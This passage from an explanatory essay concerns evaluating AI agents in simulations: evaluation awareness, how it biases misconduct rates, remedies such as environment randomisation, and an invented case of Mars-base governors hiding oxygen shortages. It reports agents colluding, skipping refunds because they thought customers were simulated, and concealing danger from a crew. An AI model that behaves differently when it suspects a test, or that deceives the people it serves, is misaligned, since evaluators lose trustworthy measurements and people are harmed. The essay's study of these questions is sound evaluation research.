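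### Agents that suspect a test

*Evaluation awareness* is an agent's recognition, stated or acted on, that it is being tested or is in a simulation. In Vending-Bench, Claude Fable 5 considered skipping a refund because the customers were part of the simulation anyway. Some agents have written that collusion was allowed because they were in a simulation. Andon Labs thought Claude Opus 4.6 had probably worked out that its market was simulated, and Radio Royal reports that the company saw this as one reason for the model's ruthless conduct.

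Agents also mistake the real world for a simulation. In the AI Village, Gemini 3 Pro described the real date, 31 December 2025, as a day "in this simulation". Early in 2025, some Village agents had mistaken themselves for humans, as Claudius did when it promised to deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer. By the end of the year, according to Tekofsky, they more often assumed they were being trained or evaluated.

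Models can become more aware during training that they are being tested. In an experimental OpenAI training run reported in September 2025, this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. A more recent chart in Petersson's talk shows how openly recent Claude models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, voiced such suspicions in tests. The scale runs from 1 to 10, but the chart's axis stops at 2.2. Scores this low can mean that a model rarely suspects a test or that it rarely writes its suspicion down.

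The effect on a study's results is easy to calculate if belief is the only difference between the simulator and real use. Let m₁ be the rate of misconduct among agents that believe they are in a test, and m₀ the rate among agents that believe the world is real. If a share p of simulated runs and a share q of real uses involve the belief in a test, then

simulated rate − real rate = (p − q)(m₁ − m₀)

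The same rate of misconduct in a simulator can correspond to different rates in real use, depending on how agents behave when they suspect a test. Suppose the simulated rate is 20%, and half of the agents suspect a test in the simulator but only 5% do in real use. If agents misbehave in 30% of cases when they suspect a test and in 10% otherwise, the real rate is 11%. If they misbehave in 10% of cases when they suspect a test and in 30% otherwise, the real rate is 29%.

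An agent that suspects it is in a simulation may misbehave because it thinks nobody can suffer, or behave well because it thinks it is being evaluated. This suspicion can also lower a capability score, as it did for Fable 5.2 in the vending business.

A developer could also mistake growing awareness for better conduct. Under the formula, if p rises from 2% to 20.6% and suspicious agents misbehave 20 percentage points less often than unsuspecting ones, measured misconduct falls by 3.7 percentage points even though the agents treat real customers no better.

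The bias disappears when p and q are equal, but that isn't always reassuring. An agent on the live internet might skip a real refund because it believes it is in a simulation and the customer doesn't exist. Tests also don't always stay inside the simulator, as the breach of Hugging Face showed.

### Do the remedies work?

One remedy is to make the simulated world more realistic. This may lower p, but Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 despite its realistic detail. A model can identify a famous benchmark from its rules, even if the emails are lifelike.

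Starting a simulation from a real agent's history seems to work better. Petersson reports that this greatly reduces the agent's apparent awareness of being in a simulation, especially in the first few turns, so it is better suited to testing a single decision than a simulated year. In a demonstration, he asked a copy of the San Francisco shop's agent whether it was in a simulation. It said it was running a real shop, which he took as a sign that it hadn't noticed the simulation.

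That answer is weak evidence. In *On Running a Real Business*, an essay on the shop's website, the original agent had written that Andon Labs could have given it a simulation but gave it a real lease instead. A copy with the same memories might repeat this even if it had begun to suspect it was in a simulation. Actions that make sense only in a simulation, such as ignoring a bill, would be stronger evidence.

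Another remedy is to tell some agents that the world is simulated, tell others that it is real and tell the rest nothing. The researcher then has to find out what each agent believed, ideally by questioning a copy of it after the run so that the question can't affect its behaviour. Suppose telling agents that the world is simulated raises the share who believe it from 30% to 80%, and misconduct rises from 12% to 22%. The statement changed the minds of half the agents, so the belief raised misconduct among them by 10/0.5 = 20 percentage points.

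This calculation assumes that the statement affects an agent's behavior only by changing its beliefs. But an agent could also read "this is a simulation" as permission to break the rules. To test for this, the researcher could add a version that says the world is simulated but asks for the conduct expected in a real shop.

Telling agents that a simulated world is real is risky because they may discover the lie. Claudius noticed that some of what it had been told about its setup was untrue. It noticed this around the time it claimed to be human, although Anthropic doesn't know why it made that claim.

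### Varying the world and the partners

Roboticists have a similar problem, because a simulated floor never has exactly the same friction as a real one. One of their solutions, *domain randomisation*, is to randomly vary friction, weight, lighting and other parameters while a robot trains, so that the real world looks like just another variation. Researchers can use the same idea to test agents.

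In the algae tank described earlier, colonies that together take 40 units a month can continue indefinitely, because the remaining 60 units double and refill the tank to its limit of 100. The 60 units must grow by a factor of at least 1.67 to refill the tank. If a researcher who is unsure of the growth factor drew it evenly from the range between 1.2 and 2 for each run, taking 40 units a month would succeed in only about 42% of long runs. Colonies that measured the growth and adjusted their harvest could succeed in all of them, and we would have more reason to expect their success to carry over.

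Researchers can vary only the parameters they have included. No range of bottle prices or delivery times would have produced Mihir's election.

Partners also need to vary. *Melting Pot* (Leibo et al., 2021) is a set of tests for reinforcement-learning agents. Developers first train a group of agents in a game. The test then places some of them among background agents they have never met, and scores only the trained agents, by their average reward. The trained agents are sometimes a minority that has to fit in with the background agents' habits and sometimes a majority that has to deal with a few strangers.

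Most language model agents don't train in the simulated world, but their developers adjust prompts and scaffolds while watching them play with particular partners. Those adjustments may not suit other partners, so a researcher can hold some back until the final test, including other models and scripted agents that cheat or never reply. The worst result matters as much as the average. In GovSim's fishery, for example, a single weaker partner made strong groups collapse early.

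Similarly, when Anthropic's employees lost interest in tricking Claudius, the company let Wall Street Journal reporters test both the old and the new setup in their newsroom. The reporters found new ways to get goods for free.

### Simulated agents as stand-ins for people

Some researchers want to use simulated agents to learn about human societies, for instance by trying out a policy on the agents first. This requires a much larger inference than predicting how an AI shopkeeper will behave, because the agents are stand-ins for the people being studied.

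Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, give as one of their two main reasons for doubt that an agent that sounds like a voter or a patient may not decide like one, since many different ways of deciding can produce equally convincing text. In Port of Mars, for example, the agents spent much less on the port's health than people with the same cultural types did.

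Their other reason is that social outcomes depend on people's surroundings as well as on what they say to each other. A government might fight false news by changing what a platform recommends, or tax fraud by making audits more likely. Agents that only exchange messages can't respond to either change unless the simulator includes recommendations or audits. Simulators also tend to treat published information as if everyone knew it. If every agent's prompt describes a new rule, the whole population learns of it on the first day, which doesn't happen in a real country.

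Li and Tao propose a formal model much like the stochastic game described earlier. An explicit *scheduler* determines who may act at each step, and a *visibility* mechanism determines who sees what. Researchers must also state what each agent knows at the start. They can then change one part at a time and check whether their conclusion holds across seeds and paraphrased prompts.

Supporters of social simulation have replied that the main obstacle is the quality of the individual agents. They argue that sufficiently human-like agents would produce a realistic society by themselves, and cite models that reproduce survey answers and voting preferences when given a demographic profile. Li and Tao answer that even very faithful agents will give misleading results in an unrealistic environment. They are right in principle, but their position paper doesn't measure whether unrealistic agents or unrealistic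 environments cause the larger error. That probably depends on what is being simulated, since surroundings matter far more when a rumour spreads through a network than when a person fills in a survey.

Another objection is that detailed rules bring back the rigid models of the past, with language models adding little. Li and Tao acknowledge the tension but argue that leaving the rules out only moves the assumptions into prompts and turn order, where they are harder to find. The sample answers in the Port of Mars prompts are one example.

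The point about surroundings applies in full to a base run by AI agents. But the simulator can use the same model that will do the job, so it doesn't matter whether the model resembles a human engineer.

### What a simulated record would justify on Mars

In an invented example, a space agency tests two models as governors of a Mars base, with 200 simulated runs each. Every run lasts a full Martian year, and the agency has checked the physics, varied the parameters and brought in unfamiliar partners. Model A hides a falling oxygen reserve from the crew in 12 runs, and model B does so in two.

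Finding a single case in the logs establishes that the behavior is possible. That is enough reason to give the crew an oxygen gauge that the governor can't alter.

A claim that a behavior recurs has to include the conditions under which it occurred. If all 12 cases happened during dust storms when the governor had orders to avoid alarming the crew, the agency can say that model A tends to hide shortages in those circumstances. It can also rerun the storms without the orders to find out whether the orders caused the concealment.

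The comparison is fairly strong, because a difference this large would occur only about once in 100 such tests if the models were equally likely to hide a shortage. The agency could reasonably prefer model B on this point if model B also does better with another scaffold, but it couldn't conclude that model B is more honest in general.

The 6% rate for model A can't be used as a forecast for a real base because it depends on how often the simulator produced storms and shortages and whether the governor suspected a test, and it leaves out any problem the designers didn't anticipate. Even a spotless record would only put an upper bound on the rate inside the simulator. No Mars base exists to provide real-world records. A sealed habitat on Earth with real pumps could provide some, although its crew, unlike one on Mars, could leave at any time.

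A bad record in simulation is easier to act on than a good one. If a governor repeatedly loses its crew in an easy world, and the team has ruled out faults in the physics and the scaffold, the agency has enough reason to reject it, since the real base will be harder. A governor that does well merits a trial in the habitat on Earth, at first as an adviser. The crew would make the decisions and record each case where the governor would have acted differently.
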